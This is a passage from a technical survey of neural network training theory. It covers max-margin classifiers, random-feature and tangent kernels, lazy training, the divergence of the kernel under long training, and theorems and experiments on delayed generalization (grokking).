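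Convergence proofs exist for simpler problems. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) treats networks without a nonlinearity, where the loss depends on the neuron distribution only through its second moments, so the same equations describe training at every width. *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (2026) proves that training an infinitely wide ReLU network with the square loss, on inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere, converges at a polynomial rate when it starts close enough to the target. This includes targets that need a continuous density of neurons. Neither result covers a nonlinear network trained with the logistic loss on separable data, where the total mass must diverge while the normalized measure converges.

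## Theorems on a fixed hidden layer and on lazy training

If the hidden layer stays fixed, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues on linear classifiers proves that training converges in direction, so this need not be assumed. The theorem applies to ordinary ReLU neurons and to any labels that the random neurons can fit. The same linear analysis applies to lazy training, in which both layers change, but only while the weights stay close to their starting values.

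### Training only the output weights

Let $v_j=(a_j,c_j)$ be the hidden weights of neuron $j$, and let $z=(x,1)$ be the input with a constant 1 appended. Draw each $v_j$ uniformly from the unit sphere and leave it there. The output is

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\max(0,\ v_j\cdot z).$$

With the hidden layer fixed, each neuron's response to a training example is a fixed number, and the network is a linear classifier on $m$ such numbers, known as random features. Gradient descent on the logistic loss therefore converges in direction to the output weights with the largest margin for their Euclidean length. Chizat and Bach prove that, with suitable step sizes, the gap between the current margin and the largest one shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt t$.

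The limit for large $m$ follows from a property of support vector machines. If part of the vector $b$ is orthogonal to the feature vectors of all $n$ training examples, it makes $b$ longer without changing any training output. The best $b$ is thus a combination of those $n$ feature vectors, and the solution depends on the features only through their inner products,

$$\hat k(x,x')=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\max(0,\ v_j\cdot z)\,\max(0,\ v_j\cdot z').$$

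By the law of large numbers, $\hat k$ approaches the expectation

$$k(x,x')=\mathbb E_v\big[\max(0,\ v\cdot z)\,\max(0,\ v\cdot z')\big].$$

The classifier becomes a support vector machine with kernel $k$. It has the form $f(x)=\sum_i\lambda_i k(x,x_i)$, and finding the $n$ coefficients $\lambda_i$ is a convex problem. Bach and Chizat note that the width and training-time limits can be taken in either order.

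For ReLU neurons the expectation has a closed form, which Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, states for several kinds of neuron. If $\psi$ is the angle between $z$ and $z'$, and $d$ is the number of inputs,

$$k(x,x')=\frac{\|z\|\,\|z'\|}{2\pi(d+1)}\big(\sin\psi+(\pi-\psi)\cos\psi\big).$$

The bracket equals $\pi$ when the two vectors point the same way and falls to 1 when they are at right angles. Gaussian hidden weights multiply the kernel by $d+1$, which leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged.

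### Why a single neuron has an infinite kernel norm

In the infinite-width limit, a function $g(v)$ replaces the list of output weights, and the network computes

$$f(x)=\int g(v)\max(0,\ v\cdot z)\,d\tau(v),$$

where $\tau$ is the uniform distribution on the sphere. The kernel norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal F_2}$ is the smallest possible root mean square of $g$, that is, the smallest value of $\left(\int g^2\,d\tau\right)^{1/2}$ among all $g$ that produce $f$. The corresponding largest margin is

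$$\gamma_2=\max_{\|f\|_{\mathcal F_2}\le1}\ \min_i\ y_if(x_i).$$

Apart from the factor of 2 explained earlier, the variation norm uses the mean of $|g|$ where the kernel norm uses the root mean square of $g$. It also allows limits in which all the weight is concentrated on a few directions. The mean of $|g|$ never exceeds the root mean square of $g$, so every function with a finite kernel norm has a finite variation norm.

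A single neuron shows that the converse is false. We can approximate a neuron with hidden vector $v_0$ by setting $g=1/\delta$ on a small cap around $v_0$ that covers a fraction $\delta$ of the sphere, and $g=0$ elsewhere. The mean of $|g|$ is 1 for every $\delta$, but the root mean square is $1/\sqrt\delta$, which goes to infinity as the cap shrinks.

The root mean square rises quickly with dimension. With one input, the sphere is a circle, a cap that reaches 30 degrees to either side covers a sixth of it, and the root mean square is about 2.4. With 15 inputs, a cap of the same angular radius covers about 3.5 millionths of the sphere, and the root mean square is about 530.

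The cap calculation doesn't rule out writing the neuron with a smaller kernel norm, but smoothness does. Each ReLU has a kink, and averaging over many directions with a square-integrable $g$ smooths the kinks. Bach and Chizat note that the kernel norm is infinite unless the function has at least $d/2$ derivatives. A single ReLU neuron isn't differentiable at its kink, so its kernel norm is infinite, while its variation norm is at most 2.

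This restriction has a computational benefit. Approximating a function with a moderate kernel norm to within an error of $\varepsilon$ typically takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ random neurons, even in high dimensions.

### Linearizing both layers

When both layers train, the output is no longer linear in the weights, but close to the starting weights $w_0$ it is approximately linear:

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_wf(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

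The right-hand side is a fixed function plus a linear classifier on the features $\nabla_wf(w_0,x)$, though it can still be a complicated function of $x$. Every smooth model stays close to its linearization for the first few steps of training, but a lazy model stays close until training stops.

Chizat and colleagues attribute lazy training to the scale of the model's output. Suppose a model $h$ starts with an output of zero and its predictions are $\alpha h(w,x)$ for some large number $\alpha$. Training only has to change $h$ by $1/\alpha$ to change a prediction by 1, so the weights hardly move and the gradient of $h$ hardly changes.

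To make this precise, they compare the relative fall in the loss over one gradient step with the relative change in the model's gradient. For the square loss with targets $y^*$, training is lazy when

$$\kappa=\|h(w_0)-y^*\|\,\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2}$$

is much smaller than 1. Here $Dh$ and $D^2h$ are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ divides $\kappa$ by $\alpha$, provided the initial output stays bounded. A common way to ensure this is to duplicate every initial neuron and flip the sign of the copy's output weight, which makes the initial output exactly zero.

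For a two-layer network with a prefactor $s(m)$ and smooth neurons whose initial outputs average to zero, the expected $\kappa$ is at most of order

$$\frac1{\sqrt m}+\frac1{m\,s(m)}.$$

Both terms vanish as the width grows if $s(m)=1/\sqrt m$, but the second stays constant with the mean-field prefactor $1/m$.

Chizat and colleagues also prove that, over any fixed training period, the weights move by an amount of order $1/\alpha$, and the outputs of the model and its linearization differ by an amount of the same order. The constants in both bounds can grow exponentially with the length of the period. This result covers the logistic loss, but their bounds for unlimited training do not. Those bounds require a strongly convex loss, meaning one whose curvature stays above some positive number, and the logistic loss becomes flat as the outputs grow.

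### The tangent kernel

The linearized model has its own kernel, the inner product of the initial gradients at two inputs. In a wide two-layer ReLU network with standard Gaussian hidden weights, initial output weights of $\pm1$ and a prefactor of $1/\sqrt m$, this tangent kernel approaches

$$K(x,x')=\mathbb E_v\big[\max(0,v\cdot z)\max(0,v\cdot z')\big]+z\cdot z'\ \mathbb P\big(v\cdot z>0,\ v\cdot z'>0\big).$$

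The first term comes from the output weights and is the kernel of the frozen network, apart from the factor $d+1$. The second term comes from the hidden weights. Two random half-spaces overlap with probability $(\pi-\psi)/2\pi$, so the total is

$$K(x,x')=\frac{\|z\|\,\|z'\|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\psi+2(\pi-\psi)\cos\psi\big).$$

The functions available to the linearized model have the form

$$f(x)=\int g(v)\max(0,\ v\cdot z)\,d\mu(v)+\int_{v\cdot z>0}q(v)\cdot z\,d\mu(v),$$

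where $\mu$ is the Gaussian distribution of the hidden weights and $q(v)$ is a vector that describes how far the neuron starting at $v$ moves. The squared norm is the smallest possible value of $\int(g^2+\|q\|^2)\,d\mu$. Setting $q=0$ recovers $\mathcal F_2$, so the new space contains the old one. It also contains rougher functions, because the second integral averages functions that jump where $v\cdot z=0$, whereas the first averages functions that only have a kink there.

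The second integral also gives linear functions a small norm. If $q(v)$ is the same vector $u$ for every neuron, the integral is $u\cdot z/2$, because half of all Gaussian vectors satisfy $v\cdot z>0$. But the norm is still a root mean square over randomly chosen neurons, so the model can't concentrate its weight on a few directions while keeping the norm bounded, as it can with the variation norm.

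If the width goes to infinity first and the training time second, the classifier becomes the max-margin classifier for $K$. The infinite-width limit turns the network into its linearization, and the theorem for linear classifiers then gives the limit in training time. The fixed function $f(w_0,x)$ does not affect the limiting classifier because it stays bounded while the rest of the output grows to infinity.

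### How wide the network has to be

Early theorems on lazy training required very large widths, such as a number of neurons proportional to $n^6$ in one result for the square loss. In *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, Ji and Telgarsky (2019) proved that for the logistic loss, a width polylogarithmic in $n$ and in the inverse target error is enough.

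Their network has a prefactor of $1/\sqrt m$, output weights frozen at random signs and Gaussian hidden weights that train. It has no offsets, and every input has length 1. Only the second term of the tangent kernel is therefore involved. Their margin assumption is that there is a function $q$, with $\|q(v)\|\le1$ for every $v$, such that

$$y\int_{v\cdot x>0}q(v)\cdot x\,d\mu(v)\ \ge\ \gamma$$

for essentially every labelled example $(x,y)$ that the data source can produce. The assumption excludes label noise. It is also stricter than a kernel margin with the same $\gamma$, because it limits the movement of every neuron instead of the root mean square.

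Under this assumption, fix a target $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and let

$$A=\sqrt{2\log(4n/\delta)}+\log(4/\epsilon).$$

If the width is at least $65{,}536\,A^2/\gamma^8$, gradient descent with a constant step size $\eta\le1$ brings the average training loss over the first $32A^2/(\gamma^2\eta\epsilon)$ steps below $\epsilon$. For the step with the lowest training loss, the probability of misclassifying a new example is at most

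$$2\epsilon+\frac{16A}{\gamma^2\sqrt n}+6\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Up to logarithmic factors, a test error of $\epsilon$ thus takes about $1/(\gamma^4\epsilon^2)$ examples and $1/(\gamma^2\epsilon)$ steps.

The proof compares the trained weights with a reference point, reached by moving from the initial weights in the direction given by the function $q$. This move pushes the output toward the correct label on every training example at a rate of about $\gamma$. Because the logistic loss has an exponential tail, moving a distance proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)/\gamma$ is enough to make the linearized loss small. Ji and Telgarsky show that gradient descent also stays close to its starting point, within a distance about $1/\gamma$ times as large. This distance is spread over all $m$ neurons, so each moves by at most $16A/(\gamma^2\sqrt m)$. At the smallest width the theorem allows,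 this bound is $\gamma^2/16$, which is too small for many neurons to switch on or off at any given training example.

The dependence on the margin is much less favourable. With $\gamma=0.1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\epsilon=\delta=0.01$, the theorem requires about $9\times10^{14}$ neurons. Its bound on the test error is then above 100, and any bound above 1 is vacuous. Reducing the bound to about 0.1 would take about 50 billion examples. The result is therefore important for how the width scales with $n$ and $\epsilon$, but it doesn't explain the accuracy of any particular network.

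In this kind of analysis, the required width must depend to some extent on the margin $\gamma$. Ji and Telgarsky consider a dataset in which the label depends on only two of $d$ coordinates and the margin is at least $1/(60d)$. If the width is below about $\sqrt d/4$, then with probability at least one half the initial gradients can't separate even four of the points. This lower bound on the width grows like $\gamma^{-1/2}$, far more slowly than the $\gamma^{-8}$ in the theorem. A narrower network might still learn the task, but its neurons would have to move further than a lazy analysis allows.

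The theorem covers a limited number of steps and guarantees a small loss and a small test error. Many classifiers other than the max-margin one could achieve both, so the theorem does not show whether the classifier maximizes a margin.

### How long training stays lazy

A model with one weight and one training example shows why the order of the limits matters. Let the output be $f=\alpha(w^2-1)$, start at $w=1$ and use the exponential loss $e^{-f}$. The tangent kernel is the squared derivative of the output,

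$$(2\alpha w)^2=4\alpha^2\Big(1+\frac f\alpha\Big).$$

If we measure time so that the kernel starts at 1, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{df}{dt}=\Big(1+\frac f\alpha\Big)e^{-f}.$$

A perfectly lazy model would have a constant kernel and an output of $\log(1+t)$. The actual kernel has doubled by the time the output reaches $\alpha$.

| Scale $\alpha$ | Kernel at $t=10^6$, relative to the start | Time at which the kernel has doubled |
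|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.47 | 11,600 |
| 100 | 1.14 | about $10^{43}$ |
| 1,000 | 1.014 | about $10^{434}$ |

The kernel becomes constant at any fixed time as $\alpha$ grows, but it still goes to infinity if $\alpha$ is fixed and training continues.

In a two-layer network with a prefactor of $1/\sqrt m$, $\sqrt m$ plays roughly the role of $\alpha$. The outputs grow like $\log t$, so by this estimate training stays lazy as long as $\log t \ll \sqrt m$, or $m \gg (\log t)^2$. Ji and Telgarsky's width has the same form, since it grows like $(\log(1/\epsilon))^2$ and the number of steps is roughly proportional to $1/\epsilon$.

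However, the error in the direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$, so training gets close to the max-margin classifier for the tangent kernel only when $\log t$ is large. The network must therefore be wide enough to remain lazy for an extremely long time. This is possible in principle, but if training stops once the network fits its data, the network may be lazy and still far from the kernel's max-margin solution.

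### Unlimited training at a fixed width

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that the kernel description eventually fails for a network of any finite width. They study fully connected and residual ReLU networks, which include the two-layer case, under gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss. With two classes this is the logistic loss. Let $K_t$ be the tangent kernel computed from the weights at time $t$, let $K$ be its infinite-width limit at the start, and let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of values $K(x_i,x_j)$. Then there are inputs $x$ and $x'$ for which

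$$\sup_{t\ge0}|K_t(x,x')-K(x,x')|\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda_0}{2n^2}.$$

The right-hand side is positive and doesn't depend on the width, so widening the network can't make the drift disappear if training never stops.

The proof is by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to $K$, its smallest eigenvalue on the training set would stay above some positive number. The loss would then fall to zero and the outputs on the training examples would go to infinity. Unbounded outputs require unbounded weights, which make the gradients and hence the kernel unbounded, so the kernel could not have stayed close to $K$.

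Yu and colleagues illustrated the theorem with six points spaced evenly around a circle, with alternating labels. At the start of training, the kernels of networks with widths from 200 to 2,000 became more stable as the width increased. They then trained a network with three hidden layers and a width of 2,000 for 10,000 epochs. Its outputs kept growing at all six points, and its kernel kept moving away from its initial values. In a second experiment, a four-layer network of width 500 learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Over 100,000 epochs, the kernel values at three selected inputs also kept growing.

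Neither training experiment compares several widths, so neither tests the prediction, from the theory for fixed training times, that wider networks drift more slowly. Yu and colleagues also point out that they have no rate for the drift and haven't proved that the kernel goes to infinity.

For the two-layer network here, Lyu and Li's results imply the stronger conclusion that $K_t(x_i,x_i)$ goes to infinity for every training example once gradient flow has fitted every training label. They prove that $\|w\|$ goes to infinity while the normalized margin stays above a positive number, so $|f|$ on each training example is at least a constant times $\|w\|^2$. The output is homogeneous of degree 2, so $w\cdot\nabla_wf=2f$ and $\|\nabla_wf\|\ge2|f|/\|w\|$. The gradient norm on each training example therefore grows at least in proportion to $\|w\|$, which makes $K_t(x_i,x_i)$ grow without bound.

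But a growing kernel doesn't have to produce a different classifier. If every value of $K_t$ were multiplied by the same factor, the network would follow the same path at a different speed and reach the same max-margin solution. The solution can differ only if the kernel changes shape, and the theorem's lower bound doesn't distinguish a change of shape from a change of size. Chizat and Bach's two-dimensional simulation, in which the classifier moved away from the tangent-kernel solution, is more direct evidence that the shape can change.

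Yu and colleagues' theorem rules out a proof that a finite network trained forever reaches the tangent kernel's max-margin classifier by staying close to its linearization. This is narrower than their conclusion that using the tangent kernel to study classification networks "is not a good choice". The theorem doesn't affect the result for infinite width followed by infinite time, or Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, which covers a limited number of steps. It also doesn't affect the case of a frozen hidden layer, where the gradient with respect to the output weights never changes, so the kernel is constant at every width.

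### Penalties and soft labels

Training can stay lazy forever if something stops the outputs from growing. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove this for wide networks with smooth neurons under two modifications of the cross-entropy loss. Under both, the network differs from its linearization by at most order $(\log m)^c/\sqrt m$ at all times and for all inputs, where $c$ depends on the architecture.

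The first modification adds the penalty $\frac\beta2\|w-w_0\|^2$ to the loss. Gradient flow never raises the total, so if $L_0$ is the initial loss,

$$\|w(t)-w_0\|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2L_0}\beta}.$$

This radius doesn't grow with the width. Within a fixed radius, the second derivatives of the network shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt m$, so a wide enough network is almost linear in its weights everywhere training can reach. The penalty has to pull the weights towards their starting point, because ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero and can take the network out of the lazy regime.

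The second modification replaces hard labels with soft ones that give every class a nonzero probability. If an example belongs to the positive class with probability 0.95, the best output for it is $\log(0.95/0.05)\approx2.94$, so training has a finite target.

Both modifications save the kernel description but change what the network learns. With the penalty, the infinitely wide network approaches the solution of a kernel logistic regression,

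$$\min_f\ \sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-y_if(x_i)}\big)+\frac\beta2\|f-f(w_0,\cdot)\|_K^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_K$ is the norm that belongs to the tangent kernel. This is a finite function that trades the loss against the norm, and in general its direction isn't the max-margin one. If $\beta$ goes to zero after the width has gone to infinity, the max-margin classifier returns. The norm of the solution then grows, and among functions with a very large norm the loss depends mainly on the smallest margin. But a smaller $\beta$ also allows the weights to move further, so the network must be wider to stay lazy.

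Training with soft labels and no penalty doesn't generally produce a max-margin solution, even in the limit. If all the labels have the same softness, the network fits outputs of exactly $+2.94$ or $-2.94$ on every training example while staying as close as possible to its initial function in the kernel norm. This amounts to regression, whereas a support vector machine only requires each output to reach a minimum size, so examples far from the boundary may exceed it. If the initial function is zero, the two methods agree when every training example lies exactly on the margin, but otherwise they usually differ.

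Plenk and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even MNIST test. With hard labels, the kernel diverged as before. With soft labels, it converged but moved noticeably from its initial values. A penalty of $\beta=0.01$ kept it nearly constant, even in a fairly narrow network. They explain the movement under soft labels by noting that their theorem requires a wider network in that case.

### The case for the kernel description

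The main advantage of the kernel description is that it leads to convex problems that existing methods can solve. The kernel results also give explicit widths and step counts, and they cover ordinary ReLU neurons on a finite training set. Chizat and Bach's theorem on training both layers describes a more flexible kind of learning but has none of these advantages.

Lazy training also extends to deep networks because linearization works at any depth, unlike the mean-field argument. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2024) proves that for noiseless data with a tangent-kernel margin of $\gamma$, a network with $L$ hidden layers of smooth neurons reaches an expected test loss of order $e^{O(L)}/(\gamma^2n)$, up to logarithmic factors, after about $n$ steps. The width again needs to grow only polylogarithmically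 with $n$, although the power of $\log(n)/\gamma$ in this requirement rises with depth.

Chizat and colleagues note that standard random initialization leads to lazy training as all of a network's layers become infinitely wide. In very wide networks with more than two layers and independent, zero-mean initial weights, an initialization of this kind is almost unavoidable, because other scales make the initial gradients explode or vanish.

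The main objection is that the random initial weights determine the kernel before training starts, so training can combine the resulting features but can't replace them with better ones. Taheri and colleagues give an example where the label depends on two of $d$ coordinates. Known guarantees for lazy training then require about $d^2$ examples, while a network whose neurons move a long way needs only about $d$, up to logarithmic factors.

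Image networks also did much worse when Chizat and colleagues forced them to train lazily. On CIFAR-10, a widened VGG-11 network reached a test accuracy of 89.7% with standard training and 61.7% when linearized. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. An earlier method with fixed random features had reached 84.2%, so fixed features alone don't explain such a large gap.

These results are weak evidence about max-margin classifiers, however, because the linearized networks didn't fit their training data. Their training accuracies were only 61.0% and 55.0%, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to poor conditioning, meaning that gradient descent progresses extremely slowly in some directions. Other researchers' linearized network, with an architecture designed to avoid this problem, reached a test accuracy of 77.4%. Much of the gap may therefore exist because the linearized models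 are hard to train, and the experiments don't show how well their max-margin solutions would have done.

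## The passage from the kernel solution to a larger-margin solution

In Chizat and Bach's two-dimensional simulation, one network approached the tangent-kernel classifier early in training and the variation-norm classifier later. The network had 1,000 ReLU neurons, and its initial weights came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 40. Chizat and Bach needed an initial step size inversely proportional to the scale of these weights to make the early stage visible.

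If the larger-margin solution predicts better than the kernel solution, test accuracy improves long after the network has fitted its training data. This delayed generalization has been known as grokking since 2022, when researchers reported it in networks learning modular arithmetic. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) counts Chizat and Bach's simulation as an earlier observation of it.

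### A theorem for large initial weights and small weight decay

In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved when the change happens in training with small weight decay. They studied gradient flow on the average exponential loss plus a penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$, where $w$ stands for all the weights. They made the following assumptions.

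- The output is homogeneous of some degree $D$ in the weights and has continuous second derivatives. This excludes the ReLU, and even the squared ReLU.
- Training starts from $\alpha\bar w$, where $\bar w$ is a fixed vector and $\alpha$ is large. The initial output is zero for every input.
- The tangent kernel at $\bar w$ can separate the training data.
- As $\alpha$ grows, $\lambda$ shrinks like a fixed power of $1/\alpha$.

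Now let $\alpha$ go to infinity. For any constant $c$ between 0 and 1, the classifier at time

$$\frac{1-c}{\lambda}\log\alpha$$

approaches the max-margin classifier for the tangent kernel. But at some moment between $\frac1\lambda\log\alpha$ and $\frac{1+c}{\lambda}\log\alpha$, the direction of the weights comes arbitrarily close to a KKT point of the network's own margin problem,

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(w,x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

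Since $c$ can be as small as one likes, the change takes up a vanishing share of the training time before it.

The theorem holds at any width and doesn't assume that training converges. In a wide enough two-layer network, the best solution of the margin problem is the max-margin classifier for the variation norm, but the theorem guarantees only a KKT point of that problem. As *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) points out, the theorem therefore doesn't prove that test accuracy eventually improves.

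Lyu and colleagues do prove this for one regression problem, completing a low-rank matrix from some of its entries. In the kernel stage, the model fits the known entries and fills in the rest with zeros. If training continues indefinitely, it recovers the whole matrix up to a small error.

The theorem also doesn't cover what happens after the moment when the weights are near the KKT point. For regression, Boursier and colleagues describe the whole later stage, without requiring large initial weights. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the weights first reach a set of solutions that fit the data. Then, at times of order $1/\lambda$, they move along that set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. The proof doesn't cover separable classification, where no finite weights bring the loss to zero.

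### How the weights shrink without turning

In ordinary lazy training, the weights stay close to their starting values. Here they shrink enormously, but their direction hardly changes. Weight decay alone would give $w(t)=s\bar w$ with $s=\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$. Let $\delta=w/s-\bar w$ be the departure from this path, relative to the current scale. Homogeneity and the zero initial output then give

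$$f(w,x)\approx s^D\,\nabla f(\bar w,x)\cdot\delta.$$

While $s^D$ is large, a tiny $\delta$ can fit the data, so the linear approximation around $\bar w$ stays accurate. The network behaves like a kernel classifier even though its weights may have lost most of their length. As $s$ falls, $\delta$ has to grow to keep the outputs large enough to fit the data. Once $s$ is of order 1, $\delta$ is as large as $\bar w$ and the approximation fails.

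Suppose $D=2$, $\alpha=100$, $\bar w$ has length 1 and the tangent kernel's largest margin is also 1. An output of 5 on every training example then requires these departures:

| Time, as a share of $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$ | Scale $s$ | $s^2$ | Length of $\delta$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10,000 | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 75% | 3.2 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 5 (approximation fails) |

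The network fits its training data long before the kernel stage ends. A bound in Lyu and colleagues' proof implies that in this example the loss falls below 0.01 by time 0.08, while for $\lambda=0.001$ the kernel stage ends around time 4,600.

The table also suggests that the change isn't very sharp at realistic scales. The required $\delta$ grows from 0.05 to 5 over the second half of the period. Plots of grokking usually have a logarithmic time axis, on which a doubling of training time takes up little space, so the change looks like a jump.

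This mechanism works only if the weights are pulled towards zero. Plenk and colleagues use a penalty that pulls them towards their starting values instead, which keeps training lazy.

### Modular addition

Lyu and colleagues tested the roles of initial scale and weight decay on addition modulo 97. The task is to predict the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 97, so there are 97 classes and 9,409 possible pairs. They trained a two-layer ReLU network of width 1,024 on 40% of the pairs, using full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001.

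Training accuracy reached 100% within about a million steps, while test accuracy was still close to chance (about 1%). Test accuracy jumped to 100% after roughly ten times as many steps. With these settings, $1/\lambda$ corresponds to 5 million steps, so the jump came at about $2/\lambda$. This agrees with the theorem's time scale, although the theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks and this run started from weights of the usual size.

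Larger initial weights delayed the jump when Lyu and colleagues multiplied the usual initial scale by factors of up to 100. They set the output weights to zero so that every network started with an output of zero. Stronger weight decay made the jump happen earlier, but decay above a small threshold prevented the network from fitting even the training data.

Lyu and colleagues argue that a homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every weight norm, so the norm can matter only through its effect on training. This is their objection to an older explanation, that networks generalize only when their weight norm lies within a certain narrow range.

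### When the later solution is worse

Nothing in the theorem requires the second classifier to be better. Lyu and colleagues show this with a simple network whose output is

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^d(u_k^2-v_k^2)\,x_k,$$

starting from $u_k=v_k=\alpha$. This is always a linear classifier, with weights $u_k^2-v_k^2$. In the kernel stage, it approaches the classifier with the largest margin relative to the L2 norm of these weights. The best solution of the later problem has the largest margin relative to their L1 norm. The contrast is the same as between the kernel norm and the variation norm, with input coordinates in place of neurons.

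In one experiment, each input had 100,000 coordinates of $\pm1$, and only three of them determined the label. Standard bounds suggest that the number of examples needed is proportional to 300,000 for the L2 solution and to about 100 for the L1 solution. With 256 examples, the network fitted the training set quickly but predicted new labels poorly. Much later, its test accuracy jumped to 100%.

Lyu and colleagues showed the opposite case, which they call misgrokking. They separated two classes of Gaussian points by a gap of 25 along a random direction. With only 32 training examples, the network soon reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but after much longer training, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the level expected by chance.

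The true direction has a large L2 margin, but it spreads its weight over all coordinates. The absolute entries of a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions add up to about $0.8\sqrt d$, so dividing by the L1 norm makes this margin much smaller. In high dimensions, a few coordinates that happen to match the 32 training labels can then give a larger L1 margin.

A larger margin therefore does not always improve predictions. The later problem favours a larger margin relative to the network's own weight norm, and in the second experiment this made the predictions worse. A larger margin helps if the true rule also has a large margin in that norm. For example, a rule that depends on three coordinates has a large margin in the L1 norm.

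### Without weight decay

Without weight decay, the weights don't shrink, so the network leaves the kernel stage only once its outputs reach order $\alpha^D$. The outputs grow like $\log t$, so this takes time exponential in $\alpha^D$, compared with only $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$ with weight decay.

Lyu and colleagues repeated the modular addition experiment with $\lambda=0$. To get far enough along the gradient flow, they raised the learning rate in inverse proportion to the loss. Test accuracy again reached 100%, but it rose gradually as the flow time went from about $10^{100}$ to $10^{10{,}000}$.

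Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can stop this process early. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than $2^{-23}$ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Once the output for the correct class leads the others by about 16, the computed loss is exactly zero and training no longer raises that output. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that this error explains many cases in which networks without weight decay never generalize. On addition modulo 113, the test accuracy of a network trained on 40% of the pairs stayed at chance. With more training data, test accuracy rose until the errors set in, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic.

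The same network generalized without weight decay when Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the loss with a function that grows only linearly. Its weight norm increased substantially at the same time, so a falling norm isn't necessary for delayed generalization. This is weaker evidence about margins, because losses with polynomial tails don't lead to the max-margin solution even for linear classifiers. The new loss has such a tail, falling like $1/u^2$ with two classes and outputs of $u$ and $-u$.

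### Direct tests of the weight norm

Prieto and colleagues also removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, leaving only the part that changes their direction. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. This fits the idea that the delay is the time the weights take to change direction.

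Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the norm fixed throughout training. The networks generalized at every norm they chose, but the delay before generalization grew exponentially with the norm. The mechanism above predicts something similar for losses with an exponential tail. At a fixed scale $s$, the outputs must grow to order $s^D$ before the direction can change much, and that takes exponentially long. Networks with layer normalization, which separates the scale of the weights from the function they compute, behaved differently. The delay at high norms only partly reappeared on a second task, learning the parity of a few input bits.

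When weight decay can freely shrink the norm, the delay should depend only logarithmically on the norm. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, tested such a law in 293 training runs. The delay was nearly inversely proportional to both the weight decay and the learning rate. It also correlated (0.91) with the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norms at memorization and after generalization. But most of this theory relies on a linear approximation, so agreement with it doesn't show that the network has moved from one margin problem to another.

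### Delays without a change of margin problem

A model with fixed features can produce the same timing. Xu and colleagues prove that every stage of delayed generalization occurs in ridge regression, least-squares regression with a penalty on the squared weights. With more features than examples, the training data leave some directions in weight space undetermined. Random initial weights in those directions make predictions on new inputs inaccurate, and only weight decay removes them. Each step multiplies them by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Reducing them from size $\alpha$ to size 1 therefore takes about $(\log\alpha)/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, the same formula as in Lyu and colleagues' theorem.

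This can't fully explain Lyu and colleagues' results, because their theorem and their comparison of initial scales both start from an output of zero. A model with fixed features that starts from zero on every input has no random initial function for weight decay to remove.

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) reports delayed generalization in plain logistic regression, where the features are also fixed. The delay occurs when the training data are close to the threshold between separable and inseparable, because the loss is then nearly flat in some directions.

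A weak signal can cause a delay too. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse inputs with one informative coordinate of size $\varepsilon$ and $d$ coordinates of pure noise. Their model multiplies the informative coordinate by a product of two weights, $uv$, and each noise coordinate by a single weight. Under the squared loss, the noise weights quickly fit most of the training labels, while $uv$ grows on a time scale of

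$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon(1-d/n)}.$$

With 400 examples, 360 noise coordinates and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 500 units of time. The model generalizes late without weight decay, and weight decay above about 0.00017 prevents it from reaching 95% test accuracy. Boursier and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, delayed generalization in regression requires weight decay. This model is a counterexample for the squared loss.

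In Gning and Dohmatob's model, a larger initial weight on the informative coordinate shortens the delay, which distinguishes their account from Lyu and colleagues'. Larger initial weights lengthened the delay in the modular addition experiment, as the kernel account predicts.

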